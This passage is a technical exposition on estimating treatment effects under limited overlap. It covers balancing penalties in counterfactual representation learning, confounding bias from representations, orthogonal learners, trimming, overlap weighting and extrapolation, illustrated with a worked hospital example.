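The errors on A and B are the expected squared errors in predicting outcomes for the patients who took each drug, and σ² measures the noise in the outcomes. In a randomised trial the distance is zero, so only ordinary prediction errors remain. Analysts usually can't compute K, because it depends on how abruptly the true outcomes can change. Shalit and colleagues include it in α and leave the choice of α as an open theoretical question.

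They no longer used counterfactual outcomes for tuning. On IHDP, they chose settings by comparing each estimated effect with a rough estimate based on the outcome of the nearest neighbour in the other treatment group. An analyst can do this with real data, although it may favour models that resemble nearest-neighbour prediction, and it provides little information where neighbours are far away.

They also tested the models on Jobs, a dataset that combines a randomised trial of job training with a non-randomised comparison group. The true effect for each person is unknown, so the main measure was policy risk, 1 minus the average outcome if the model's predictions determined who got the job training. The table gives results for people who were not in the models' training data.

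| Model | IHDP, individual effects | IHDP, average effect | Jobs, policy risk | Jobs, average effect on the treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 balancing network | 2.1 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| TARNet (no penalty) | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| CFR with MMD | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| CFR with Wasserstein distance | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

TARNet and CFR share an architecture, so comparing them isolates the penalty's effect much better than the 2016 comparison did. On IHDP, the penalty reduced the error for individual effects by 20%, from 0.95 to 0.76. Moving to TARNet, which has no balancing penalty, reduced this error much more, from 2.1 to 0.95. On Jobs, the penalty made no difference to policy risk, and its apparent gain for the average effect is within the margin of error.

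Shalit and colleagues suggest that the penalty helped less on Jobs because they could evaluate predictions only on the randomised participants, who were already balanced. Johansson and colleagues later added an explanation that fits the previous section's argument about instruments. In the IHDP simulation, each feature has a 60% chance of having a coefficient of zero, so the penalty can remove many uneven features without harming the predictions. In Jobs, researchers had chosen the few features because they mattered for the outcome, so the penalty had less to remove.

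The strength of the penalty, α, also matters. Johansson and colleagues made the IHDP groups more unequal by repeatedly removing the untreated children who most resembled the treated ones. CFR's error fell as α rose from 0 to about 1, but increased once α exceeded 2 because the penalty left the representation with too little information about the children.

### Learning weights for patients as well as features

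A balancing penalty doesn't weaken as data accumulate, so it can keep distorting a model even when data are plentiful. Johansson, Kallus and colleagues (2018) note in *Learning Weighted Representations for Generalization Across Designs* that standard methods of this kind stay biased even with infinite data, because they also penalise the use of predictive information.

They address this by learning a weight for each patient along with the representation. The model can then reduce the distance by giving more weight to the rare patients in a group, as well as by using their distinguishing features less. At the hospital, counting each man on A more than once makes the patients on A resemble those on B without changing the sex feature. This weighting reduces the effective sample size, as the next table shows.

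| Weight of each man on A (each woman counts once) | Remaining distance on sex | Effective sample size on A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.645 | 255 |
| 10 | 0.498 | 120 |
| 30 | 0.289 | 34 |
| 99 | 0 | 11 |

The objective therefore includes another penalty, which grows as the weights become less equal. The analyst can now trade off using sex less as a feature, relying more on five men, and tolerating some imbalance. Because the weights depend on the representation, there is less need to reweight patients on features that don't help predict the outcome.

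Johansson and colleagues prove that, with suitable penalties, this version approaches the best predictor in its model class as the data grow. The result requires ignorability and density ratios that are not too extreme, meaning that the average of their squares is finite. The guarantee would not apply if no men ever took A.

An experiment on IHDP used a deliberately small network that couldn't fit the outcomes perfectly, which is when reweighting should help most. Letting the weights vary made the model less sensitive to an excessive α, and the best results came from a large α with a weak penalty on unequal weights. When α was small, the weights made almost no difference, because changing them did little to improve the training objective.

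Assaad, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Representation Learning with Balancing Weights*, also combine weights with a balancing penalty, but calculate the weights from estimated propensity scores, e(x), before training the network. They were concerned that balancing alone might erase a moderately predictive feature just because it is very uneven. They recommend overlap weights, which are 1 − e(x) for patients on A and e(x) for patients on B. At the hospital, each woman would count 0.5 times, each man on A 0.99 times and each man on B 0.01 times. On each drug, men would then have a total weight of 4.95 and women 125, so the groups would match exactly on sex. No weight would be extreme, but men would make up less than 4% of the weighted sample, so errors about them would have little effect on training.

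Other variants change how the model measures or limits the loss of information. *Cycle-Balanced Representation Learning For Counterfactual Inference* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2021) trains a second network to tell the groups apart from their representations, and trains the first to make that impossible. It adds decoders that must reconstruct the raw features, which discourages the model from erasing sex altogether. *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025) avoids training two networks against each other, which can be unstable, and instead penalises the information the representation carries about the treatment. *Multiple Treatments Causal Effects Estimation with Task Embeddings and Balanced Representation Learning* (2025) extends the error bound to more than two treatments, which the 2016 paper had left as an open question.

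Whatever distance it uses, a balancing penalty helps only if outcomes or treatment effects vary little where overlap is poor, as Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues (2026) find in *Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities*.

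## What is lost when groups are made to look alike

Raising the penalty without limit shows what balancing can remove. The penalty then outweighs everything else in the training objective, and one way to bring it to zero is to give every patient the same representation, which Melnychuk and colleagues use as their extreme case. A model given only a constant can predict one score for everyone on A and one for everyone on B, and its best predictions are the two observed averages. Its estimated treatment effect is then the raw difference between those averages, with all the confounding left in.

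Suppose the average scores at the hospital are as follows.

| | Score on A | Score on B | Effect of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 76 | 70 | +6 |
| Men | 58 | 60 | −2 |

The hospital has 500 women and 500 men, so the average effect is +2. But women make up 98% of the patients on A and 34% of those on B, so the observed averages are 75.6 on A and 63.4 on B. A model with a constant representation therefore estimates an effect of +12.3 for everybody and would recommend A to men, who do worse on it.

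### Confounding bias and lost heterogeneity

The estimate of +12.3 combines two errors that *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) distinguishes. The first is loss of heterogeneity. One number can't describe both sexes, so even the correct average of +2 would be 4 points too low for women and 4 points too high for men. The second is representation-induced confounding bias, which accounts for the 10.3-point gap between the estimate and the correct average. This bias arises because the representation has discarded the confounder, even though the records include it.

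In symbols, let τ(x) be the average effect for patients with features x, and τ(φ) the average effect for patients who share the representation φ. Let μ_A(φ) and μ_B(φ) be the average observed scores on each drug among patients with that representation. A representation is valid if

τ(x) = τ(Φ(x)) and τ(φ) = μ_A(φ) − μ_B(φ)

Loss of heterogeneity breaks the first equation, and confounding bias breaks the second.

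A randomised trial would break only the first link, between sex and treatment. If a coin flip had decided who got A, the averages would be 67 on A and 65 on B, and a model that ignored sex would correctly estimate +2. That estimate is coarse but unbiased, and Melnychuk and colleagues argue that effects for subgroups are good enough for many decisions in medicine and policy. They therefore treat confounding bias as the main problem.

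They also write that confounding bias always implies a loss of heterogeneity, which isn't quite right for treatment effects. In the earlier example where men scored 10 points lower on both drugs, ignoring sex lost no heterogeneity in the effect but still made the estimate 6.4 points too high.

Discarding noise or instruments causes neither problem, but a balancing penalty acts on uneven confounders as well.

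The size of the penalty doesn't reveal the bias either. Clivio, Feller and Holmes (2024), in *Towards Representation Learning for Weighting Problems in Design-Based Causal Inference*, split the error of a weighted average into parts that make this clear. Suppose the hospital estimates how the 745 patients on B would have scored on A by averaging the scores of the 255 patients who took it. The estimate is 75.6, the truth is 64.0, and the error is 11.6 points. One part of the error comes from imbalance that remains in the representation. Another is the confounding bias from whatever the representation leaves out. (A third part disappears if any weights on the patients depend only on the representation.)

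| Representation | Remaining imbalance | Confounding bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 11.6 | 0 | 11.6 |
| A constant | 0 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

If the representation contains sex, the hospital can remove the error by giving the five men more weight. If the representation is a constant, the groups look perfectly balanced, but the error is just as large and no weights based on the representation can reduce it.

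### Putting limits on the bias

In this example, the hospital could find the correct average effect by estimating the effect in each sex and averaging. With hundreds of features, averaging over every kind of patient who shares a representation becomes intractable. Melnychuk and colleagues (2023) instead calculate lower and upper bounds on τ(φ).

Their method borrows a tool that statisticians normally use for confounders missing from the records. It compares a patient's odds of receiving A given all the features with the odds given only the representation. Let e(φ) be the share of patients with representation φ who took A. The parameter Γ is the smallest number, at least 1, for which every patient with that representation satisfies

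1/Γ ≤ [e(x)/(1 − e(x))] / [e(φ)/(1 − e(φ))] ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, the representation has kept all the information that predicts treatment, so it can't have introduced confounding. A larger Γ means it has lost some of that information.

An analyst has to guess Γ when the confounder is hidden. Here the confounder is recorded, so the analyst can estimate Γ by fitting one propensity model to the raw features and another to the representation. With a constant representation, the hospital's Γ is 34, which is the density ratio for men.

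The method finds the upper limit by giving as much extra weight to high scores on A and low scores on B as Γ allows, and the lower limit by doing the reverse. If scores on each drug are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 10, the limits lie 1.5 points on either side of the naive estimate when Γ is 1.2, 5.5 points when it is 2, and 22 points when it is 34. For the hospital's constant representation, that gives a range from about −10 to +34. The range includes the true average of +2 and shows that the naive estimate of +12.3 is not a sound basis for a decision.

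The limits can be much wider than necessary because Γ also rises when a representation drops an instrument, even though dropping an instrument causes no bias. The limits also apply only to the average effect for patients who share a representation, so they don't show how much heterogeneity has been lost. A narrow range around +2 would still mislead both men and women.

Melnychuk and colleagues tested a rule that recommends treatment if both limits are positive, recommends against it if both are negative, and otherwise defers. In a simulation with two features and a one-number representation, an unbalanced TARNet made the wrong recommendation for 31% of patients. With the limits, it was wrong for 18% of the patients for whom it made a recommendation. Part of any such gain comes from leaving out the hard cases, so the two rates aren't fully comparable. The limits also made the recommendations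 of some heavily balanced networks worse. On IHDP, the infant health benchmark, they raised one network's error rate from 2.4% to 8.7%.

### Keeping all the information

Another remedy is to make the representation invertible, so that an analyst could recover the raw features from it exactly. Patients with the same representation then have the same features, and both equations hold. The analyst can build such a representation with a normalising flow, a network made entirely of reversible steps, or by adding a decoder and penalising errors in reconstructing the features. Melnychuk and colleagues note that the theory behind balancing requires invertibility but that most methods don't enforce it.

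An invertible representation can't discard irrelevant features, so it loses much of the benefit of learning a representation.

An invertible representation also can't improve overlap, because a patient's propensity is the same given the representation as given the raw features. The hospital's effective sample size would still be 11, no matter how small the measured distance between the groups became.

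Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) made the wider argument in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, which concerns domain adaptation, the task of carrying a model over to a target group without outcomes from that group. The usual justification for matching the groups is a theorem of this form:

target error ≤ source error + distance between the groups + λ

where λ is the error of the best joint fit to both groups, as in the 2016 theorem. For a fixed representation, λ is a constant, and it seems natural to reduce the other two terms. But training changes the representation, and λ changes with it. Without sex, the best prediction of scores on A is one number for everybody. The true averages are 75.6 in the source and 64.0 in the target, so any single number misses at least one of them by 5.8 points or more. The analyst can't see λ rise without the target's outcomes.

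Their second objection is that matching distributions is often stricter than necessary, because with enough data a learner needs only that the source's support covers the target's. With data from a larger hospital with the same proportions, a learner could estimate men's response to A accurately, even though the distance between the groups would still be 0.645. They therefore proposed an error bound that depends on how well the source covers the target and adds a term for information lost when the representation isn't invertible. But coverage is a large-sample criterion, so it is little help with only five men.

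### When the groups contain different shares of each class

Matching the groups can be harmful even if every feature in the representation is relevant. Suppose a model learns to detect pneumonia from X-rays at a hospital where 30% of patients have it, and must then work at one where 70% do. This is compatible with covariate shift, because the same image can imply the same diagnosis at both hospitals while the second receives more images of sick lungs.

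A perfect representation would place every sick patient at 1 and every healthy patient at 0. The Wasserstein distance between the hospitals would then be 0.4, so the balancing penalty discourages the representation the analyst wants.

Suppose training matches the two distributions exactly. Any classifier that uses the representation must call the same share of patients sick at both hospitals. If that share is p, the error rate is at least |p − 0.3| at the first hospital and at least |0.7 − p| at the second. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 40 percentage points, whatever p is.

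In a worse case, the network could place the second hospital's sick patients (70%) where the first hospital's healthy patients (70%) are, and the second's healthy patients where the first's sick patients are. The distance between the two groups would be zero and every prediction at the first hospital would be correct, but every prediction at the second would be wrong. The network can do this only if it has features that distinguish the hospitals, such as marks left by different scanners. It has to treat patients with the same features alike, so good overlap between the hospitals limits the damage. Balancing is therefore most dangerous where overlap is poorest, which is also where analysts most want to use it.

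The medication example has the same problem, but with scores instead of classes. If the groups' representations match exactly, the average predicted score on A must be the same for both groups, although the true averages differ by 11.6 points.

### Stretching and contracting

Melnychuk and colleagues (2026) ask when balancing could still help. They start from the two terms that training minimises, the error in fitting outcomes and the distance between the groups, which have opposing effects on the representation.

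Fitting outcomes stretches the feature space, which leaves the head a smoother function that is easier to learn. The network predicts an outcome by applying a head h to a representation Φ(x), so the steepness of the prediction (the most it can change per unit of the features) is at most the steepness of h multiplied by the steepness of Φ. If the true score changes by up to 3 points per year of age, and the head can change by at most 1 point per unit of the representation, an accurate network must move the representation by at least 3 units per year somewhere.

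A balancing penalty alone always favours shrinking the representation, because scaling it down reduces both the Wasserstein distance and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) under common kernels.

Training on both terms stretches regions where outcomes vary and contracts regions where the groups differ most, which are the regions of low overlap. If few patients over 70 took A and scores barely change after that age, contracting the region of older patients does no harm and may reduce noise. But if scores fall steeply after 70, contracting it removes information the head needs to predict them.

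Balancing therefore assumes that outcomes or effects vary little in the regions where one group is rare, which the paper calls "low overlap – low heterogeneity". Instruments satisfy this assumption perfectly because they reduce overlap without affecting outcomes. The medication example violates it if men respond differently to A.

The proofs concern only the steepest stretch anywhere in the feature space, so applying them to particular regions is an interpretation. The result on contraction also assumes that the network can freely rescale its representation. CFR's normalisation prevents this, although training can still shrink the sex feature relative to others.

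### Correcting the estimate instead

The remedy that Melnychuk and colleagues recommend, the OR-learner (short for orthogonal representation learner), doesn't rely on the assumption. It has three stages.

1. Train a representation network on the observed outcomes, normally without a balancing penalty.
2. Estimate the propensity score e(x) and the expected scores μ_A(x) and μ_B(x), with access to all the information in the raw features.
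3. Train a small final model g to predict the treatment effect from the representation.

Nobody observes the treatment effect for an individual, so the third stage needs a substitute. In the version called the DR-learner (DR for doubly robust), a patient on A gets the value

μ_A(x) − μ_B(x) + (y − μ_A(x))/e(x)

and a patient on B gets

μ_A(x) − μ_B(x) − (y − μ_B(x))/(1 − e(x))

The first two terms are the model's own estimate of the effect. The last term corrects this estimate using the gap between the patient's actual score y and the prediction, scaled up if patients like this one rarely receive the drug.

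The correction makes the training objective Neyman-orthogonal, so small errors in the second stage have almost no effect on the third. The remaining effect depends on the product of the errors in the propensity and outcome models. If each error is 0.1, the product is 0.01. As the data grow, the final model can therefore become about as accurate as one trained with the true propensities and expected scores.

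Even with a constant representation, the final model would estimate an effect of +2 at the hospital, which is the correct average, because the second stage still adjusts for sex. This correction removes the confounding bias but can't recover the lost variation in effects.

The correction can't supply missing data either. Dividing by a tiny propensity lets a few patients dominate the result, as inverse-propensity weighting does. The experiments prevent this by setting the correction to zero when the propensity is below 0.05. At the hospital, that would drop the correction for all five men on A, and the estimate for men would depend even more on the outcome model.

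Another version, the R-learner, avoids dividing by the propensity. It minimises the average of

[(y − m(x)) − (t − e(x)) × g(Φ(x))]²

where t is 1 for A and 0 for B, and m(x) is the expected score for a patient with features x, whichever drug they took. A kind of patient counts in proportion to e(x)(1 − e(x)), which is 0.25 for women and 0.0099 for men. With a constant representation, it would estimate an effect of +5.7, close to the effect in women. This is a sound estimate for the patients whose treatment was really in doubt, but it isn't an average over everybody.

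The final model uses the representation as its input because learning a function of few variables takes much less data. For a function with two well-behaved derivatives, halving the squared error in theory takes about 150 times as much data with 25 features but 3.4 times as much with 3. The benefit depends on the effect being a function of a few underlying quantities. For example, a tumour's size, shape and density may capture what matters in a scan. The paper acknowledges that this assumption needs support from background knowledge.

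### What the experiments found

The most direct evidence on the penalty comes from the 2023 paper, which compares networks trained with and without it on three benchmarks. The first is a simulation with two features and 1,000 patients. The second is IHDP, with 672 children in the training data. The third, HC-MNIST, uses images of handwritten digits as the features, and its outcomes depend on the digit and the brightness of the image. The table shows how often the networks' recommendations differed from the best ones when they had no option to defer.

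| Network | Simulation | IHDP | HC-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARNet (no penalty) | 9.8% | 2.9% | 11.0% |
| CFR with MMD, α = 0.1 | 11.9% | 2.0% | 11.7% |
| CFR with MMD, α = 0.5 | 17.9% | 2.2% | 12.9% |
| CFR with Wasserstein distance, α = 1 | 10.9% | 1.8% | 31.2% |
| CFR with Wasserstein distance, α = 2 | 13.2% | 2.1% | 31.8% |

Every balanced network did better than TARNet on IHDP and worse in the simulation and on HC-MNIST, which fits the assumption. In the simulation and on HC-MNIST, outcomes vary strongly whether overlap is good or poor. On IHDP, overlap is poor, but many features have no effect on outcomes, and one of the two outcome functions is linear.

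The 2026 experiments instead measure how much the correction improves an already trained network. They add the 77 datasets from the 2016 ACIC causal inference competition. These datasets combine 82 real features with simulated treatments and outcomes. The table shows results for the DR-learner. The ACIC column gives the share of runs in which the correction reduced the error in the estimated effects. The other columns give the average change in that error, where negative numbers are improvements.

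| Network | ACIC 2016, runs improved | Simulation, change | HC-MNIST, change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARNet (no penalty) | 69% | −0.011 | −0.017 |
| CFR with MMD | 73% | −0.011 | −0.023 |
| CFR with Wasserstein distance | 75% | −0.001 | −0.035 |
| 2016 network, no penalty | 84% | −0.012 | −0.020 |
| 2016 network with MMD | 71% | −0.048 | −0.025 |
| 2016 network with Wasserstein distance | 76% | −0.026 | −0.050 |

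Melnychuk and colleagues cite the results for balanced networks to support their argument about balancing. The HC-MNIST results support it better than the ACIC results do. On ACIC, the correction helped unbalanced networks about as often as balanced ones, so those results are mostly evidence for the correction and little evidence about the penalty. On HC-MNIST, the correction helped balanced networks more than unbalanced ones, which suggests that balancing had added error for it to remove. The gains are modest. For the 2016 network without a penalty, the error on HC-MNIST fell from 0.70 to 0.68.

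The ACIC results do support using the representation in the final stage. The correction improved on TARNet in 69% of runs when the final model used the representation, but in only 19% when it used the raw features.

IHDP is again the exception, since balanced invertible networks beat the OR-learners there for some values of α. The DR-learner also failed to improve an unbalanced TARNet on IHDP, where the median error was 0.518 before the correction and 0.523 after. Propensities on IHDP are often extreme, which makes the correction noisy.

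### Balancing over time

Doctors often adjust treatment repeatedly in response to a patient's condition, and several models for such data include a balancing step. In the Causal Transformer and the Counterfactual Recurrent Network, this step is meant to make the representation useless for predicting the current treatment. The first model uses the architecture behind large language models, and the second processes a patient's history one time point at a time. In *An Empirical Examination of Balancing Strategy for Counterfactual Estimation on Time Series*, Huang, Meng and colleagues (2024) retrained both models without the balancing step.

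The main test simulates tumour growth under chemotherapy and radiotherapy. A parameter γ controls how strongly a patient's history determines the treatment, so a higher γ means more confounding and less overlap. The table gives the root mean squared error in predicting tumour volume five steps ahead, averaged over five runs.

| γ | Transformer, balanced | Transformer, unbalanced | Recurrent network, balanced | Recurrent network, unbalanced |
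|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 0.97 | 1.69 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 7.49 | 5.08 | 7.33 | 7.73 |

Balancing made little difference at γ = 1 and mostly did harm at higher values. At γ = 10, the errors varied so much from run to run (standard deviations of 1.7 to 3.2) that neither difference is reliable. Balancing also never clearly helped on partly simulated intensive-care records.

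Huang and colleagues also trained models at γ = 10 and tested them at lower values, a change in the mix of patients that balancing ought to handle well. At γ = 1, the balanced transformer's error five steps ahead averaged 3.6, compared with 1.3 for the unbalanced one. The balanced transformer's error again varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.0.

To find out why, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the patients' original features from the transformer's representations. At γ = 10, the decoder could do this increasingly well from the unbalanced representation but not from the balanced one, so balancing had removed information. Balancing also didn't seem to make the treatment groups more alike, since they looked about as different in plots of the representations with the balancing step as without it.

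These models balance the groups with a treatment classifier or by making the treatment unpredictable, not with a distance like CFR's. This kind of training can be unstable, so some of the harm may come from the training method rather than from balancing itself.

### When balancing still wins

The same study contains evidence in favour of balancing. Huang and colleagues compared CFR with TARNet, neither of which models time, on both datasets. On the tumour data, their errors were almost equal up to γ = 3, but at γ = 10 CFR's error was 2.4 and TARNet's was 2.8. On the intensive-care data, which use a different scale for γ, the errors at the strongest confounding were 0.37 for CFR and 0.43 for TARNet. So the balancing penalty helped most where overlap was worst, as intended. On the tumour data at γ = 10, though, two separate linear regressions, one for each treatment group, did better than both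 models, with an error of 0.96.

The other good result for CFR is on IHDP. In the 2023 paper, all four versions of CFR beat TARNet at each of the five representation sizes tested.

Small samples make such wins possible. The guarantees for OR-learners describe what happens as the data grow, and with few patients the correction can add more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias. Balancing, like other shrinkage, works best when noise causes more error than bias does. If the scores have a variance of 100, the women's average on A predicts the men's true average with lower expected error than the five men's average does when the true sex difference on A is below about 4.4 points. In a hospital with 100 times as many patients in every cell, that threshold falls to about 0.44 points, so a value of α that reduces error in the first hospital can increase it in the second.

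An analyst who believes that effects vary little where overlap is poor still has to choose α. On IHDP, the best α differed for predicting outcomes with treatment, outcomes without treatment, and the treatment effect. Melnychuk and colleagues needed the benchmark's counterfactual outcomes to find each of these values.

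## Restricting or reweighting the population instead of extrapolating

A balancing penalty keeps the original question, such as the average effect of A in all patients, but reduces the learner's reliance on the feature that makes the question hard to answer. An analyst can instead use that feature, here sex, fully and estimate the effect in a group of patients for whom the data are informative. This changes the estimand, the quantity a study sets out to estimate, including the population it refers to.

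At the hospital, the average effect of A is +2 (+6 in women and −2 in men). If the scores have a variance of 100, the estimate of that average has a standard error of 2.3 points, nearly all of it due to the five men on A. The effect in women alone has a standard error of 0.9. An analyst who studies only women can therefore estimate the +6 effect precisely, but learns nothing about the effect in men.

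### Trimming by propensity score

Trimming means dropping patients whose propensity scores are too close to 0 or 1. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, worked out where to draw the line. Dropping patients makes the sample smaller, but the remaining patients may be much easier to learn from. If outcomes are equally variable everywhere, the variance of the estimated average effect is proportional to

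(average of 1/(e(x)(1 − e(x))) among the patients kept) / (share of patients kept)

Adding a few more patients of some kind lowers this variance only if their value of 1/(e(x)(1 − e(x))) is less than twice the average among those already kept. The best rule therefore keeps everyone with a propensity between α and 1 − α, where

1/(α(1 − α)) = 2 × average of 1/(e(x)(1 − e(x))) among the patients kept

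At the hospital, the value is 4 for women and 101 for men. Since 101 is more than twice 4, the rule drops all 500 men.

If propensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, α is 0.10. Crump and colleagues found that dropping everyone with propensities outside 0.1 to 0.9 is a good approximation for many other distributions, and this became a common rule of thumb. The rule uses features and treatments but not outcomes, so an analyst can't choose the sample to get a preferred result.

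The trimming rule can discard most of a dataset. In data from a well-known study of job training, where the comparison group differed greatly from the trainees, it dropped 2,363 of 2,675 people. The variance fell by a factor of 160,000, which mainly shows that nobody could have estimated the effect on the whole sample. Most researchers using these data had instead estimated the effect on the trainees, which is a fairer comparison. The trimmed estimate had 40% of the variance of the estimate for trainees.

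### Overlap weights

Trimming discards a patient with a propensity of 0.09 and fully counts one with 0.11. The overlap weights described earlier (1 − e(x) on A and e(x) on B) make the change gradual, because each kind of patient counts in proportion to e(x)(1 − e(x)). *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (2016) proves that, when outcomes are equally variable, these weights give the smallest large-sample variance in its class of balancing weights.

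Suppose a second hospital has 1,000 patients in three age groups, and scores again have a variance of 100 within each group.

| Age | Patients | Patients on A | Propensity | Effect of A | e(1 − e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 400 | 200 | 0.50 | +8 | 0.25 |
| 50 to 70 | 400 | 60 | 0.15 | +2 | 0.13 |
| Over 70 | 200 | 4 | 0.02 | −10 | 0.02 |

The next table shows how much each age group contributes to the answer under each method.

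| Population | Under 50 | 50 to 70 | Over 70 | Average effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40% | 40% | 20% | +2.0 | 1.22 |
| Trimmed to 0.1–0.9 | 50% | 50% | 0% | +5.0 | 0.86 |
| Overlap-weighted | 64.5% | 33% | 2.5% | +5.6 | 0.80 |

Although overlap weighting nominally keeps the over-70s, it moves the answer further than trimming does because it also favours the under-50s over the middle group. Both methods give correct results for the populations they target, but for the original population, trimming is off by 3.0 points and overlap weighting by 3.6. These errors are two and a half to three times the standard error that the analyst was trying to avoid.

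Another option is to estimate the average effect only among patients who took A, which is +6.4 here. This effect can still be estimated if some kinds of patient never take A. *Using Balancing Weights to Target the Treatment Effect on the Treated* (2022) finds that weights chosen to balance the features directly can often estimate it when inverse-propensity weights fail. If overlap is even worse, neither method works well, and the paper suggests switching to overlap weights.

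### When changing the question is harmless

The gap between the overlap-weighted effect and the full-population effect is

(covariance of e(x)(1 − e(x)) with the treatment effect) / (average of e(x)(1 − e(x)))

If A has the same effect on everyone, the covariance is zero, and the analyst gets a smaller standard error without changing the average effect. The gap is also zero if effects vary but are unrelated to overlap.

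In medicine, overlap and treatment effect may well be related. Doctors might rarely give A to patients over 70 because they expect it to harm them. The patients with the least overlap would then also have the most unusual effects, and a reported 5-point benefit would hide a 10-point loss for one patient in five.

Whether it is acceptable to restrict or reweight the population depends on the decision. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* argues that the overlap population is often of interest because it consists of people who could plausibly have received either treatment. A doctor undecided between treatments A and B is treating such a patient. But a hospital considering A for everyone needs the average effect over everyone. *Estimating Population Average Causal Effects in the Presence of Non-Overlap* (Nethery, Mealli and Dominici, 2018) makes this argument for environmental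 health, where regulators want to know how much disease a pollutant causes in the whole population.

Crump and colleagues value their trimmed population because the data allow a precise estimate for it, and they don't claim that it is interesting in itself. Such an estimate may be enough if the question is whether a drug harms anyone at all. They recommend reporting it alongside the estimate for the full population, which seems hard to object to. The danger is that the trimmed estimate replaces the full one and readers don't notice.

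*Posterior Predictive Treatment Assignment for Estimating Causal Effects with Limited Overlap* (Zigler and Cefalu, 2017) warns that changing the estimand for mathematical convenience makes results harder to interpret, especially when the change depends on estimated propensities. Its method repeatedly simulates each patient's treatment from the propensity model and includes the patient only when the simulated treatment differs from the actual one. A patient over 70 on A would be in about 98% of the simulated samples, and one on B in about 2%. These proportions match the overlap weights, and the method likewise doesn't restore the original population, but it does carry the uncertainty in the propensities into the final result.

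The overlap-weighted population also depends on which features the analyst puts in the propensity model. At the first hospital, the overlap-weighted effect is +5.7, the same as the R-learner's estimate. Suppose half the women attend a clinic that gives A to 90% of them, the other half attend one that gives it to 10%, and the clinic affects scores only through the drug. Adding the clinic to the model reduces each woman's e(1 − e) from 0.25 to 0.09 but leaves the men's at about 0.01. Men then get relatively more weight, and the effect falls to +5.2, even though both analyses adjust for all the confounding. *Optimal Covariate Adjustment beyond the Average Treatment Effect* (2026) shows that dropping an instrument generally changes the target under overlap weights, so the usual advice to drop instruments can't be treated as advice about variance alone.

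The same paper shows that the earlier advice to keep features that predict only the outcome can fail for estimates of the effect on the treated. In one of its designs, adding a feature that predicts untreated outcomes reduced the lowest attainable variance by 21% when treatment was common but increased it by 14% when treatment was rare.

*A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection* (Barnard, 2024) separates the estimator's statistical bias from the mismatch between the population studied and the population of interest. Analysts can then state how much they care about each before choosing an estimand.

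### Shrinking the answer instead of the feature

An analyst doesn't have to choose one population or the other. Rothenhäusler (2021), in *Model selection for estimation of causal parameters*, proposes a compromise:

(1 − w) × full-population estimate + w × overlap-weighted estimate

The target is still the effect in the full population. The adjustment for confounding still makes full use of features such as age, and the only cautious step is moving the final estimate toward a more stable one.

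Let g be the true gap between the two effects and v the variance of the estimated gap. With equally variable outcomes, the best w is

v/(v + g²)

At the second hospital, v is 0.85 and g is 3.6, so the best w is 0.06. If g were 0.9, w would be about 0.5, and if A had the same effect at every age, w would be 1. As with the four men earlier, the estimate should move more when the noise is large compared with the true difference.

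The analyst has to estimate g from the same data. Noise makes the square of the observed gap too large by v on average, so Rothenhäusler subtracts an estimate of v and replaces any negative result with zero. The method then picks the w with the smallest estimated sum of squared bias and variance.

This can go wrong when the gap is moderate. If the true gap were 1.5 points, the observed one would be smaller than 0.92 in about 26% of samples. In those samples, the estimated bias would be zero, and the method would move as far as it could toward the overlap-weighted answer.

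Rothenhäusler's simulation of 1,000 people shows this pattern. Half had a propensity of 0.7 and half had 0.05, and they were divided at random into three subgroups. When the method estimated the effects in all three subgroups together, its error was similar to or lower than that of the full-population estimator, however much the effects varied. With only one subgroup, it did worse than the full-population estimator if the effects in the two propensity groups differed by about 0.5 to 2.4 standard deviations of the outcome noise. Estimating several effects at once helps because random errors in the estimated biases partly cancel. The 95% intervals, which allow for the choice of w, contained the true effect 93% to 97% of the time.

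### Extrapolating from the region of overlap

Nethery and colleagues keep the original population by extending trends from units with good overlap to the rest. They developed the method to study whether natural gas compressor stations raise cancer mortality, using data on 978 US counties.

1. A propensity value belongs to the region of overlap if more than a chosen number of people from each group have propensities close to it.
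2. Within that region, an ensemble of regression trees estimates each person's treatment effect.
3. A spline, which is a smooth curve made of joined polynomials, describes how these effects vary with the propensity, the features and the observed outcome. The method extends the spline to people outside the region.

The method assumes that trends in the effect continue beyond the region of overlap and that the gaps in the data are due to chance. To reflect the uncertainty of extrapolating, it increases the variance of each person's effect with their distance from the region. The variance grows by the range of effects inside the region for every 0.1 of distance in propensity.

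The simulations had 500 people, and a parameter controlled how many lacked overlap. Each cell gives the absolute bias, followed by how often the 95% interval contained the true average effect.

| Propensity model | Region without overlap | Trees alone | Trees and spline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Small | 0.03, 99% | 0.01, 100% |
| Correct | Large | 0.08, 71% | 0.03, 100% |
| Wrong | Small | 0.13, 12% | 0.11, 62% |
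| Wrong | Large | 0.24, 1% | 0.21, 35% |

The spline always helped, but the extra variance didn't correct the intervals when the propensity model was wrong. Trimming moved the estimates further from the full-population effect.

*Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap* extrapolates across estimands instead of across patients. It weights each kind of patient by

(e(x)(1 − e(x)))^β

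Setting β = 0 weights everyone equally, and β = 1 gives overlap weights. The method estimates the effect at many values of β where the estimates are fairly stable, fits a polynomial to them, and takes the polynomial's value at β = 0. It assumes that the polynomial approximates the true curve with negligible error.

At the second hospital, the true weighted effects are +5.6 at β = 1, +5.0 at 0.75 and +4.3 at 0.5. A straight line fitted to these points gives +3.1 at β = 0 and a quadratic gives +2.3, while the correct value is +2.0.

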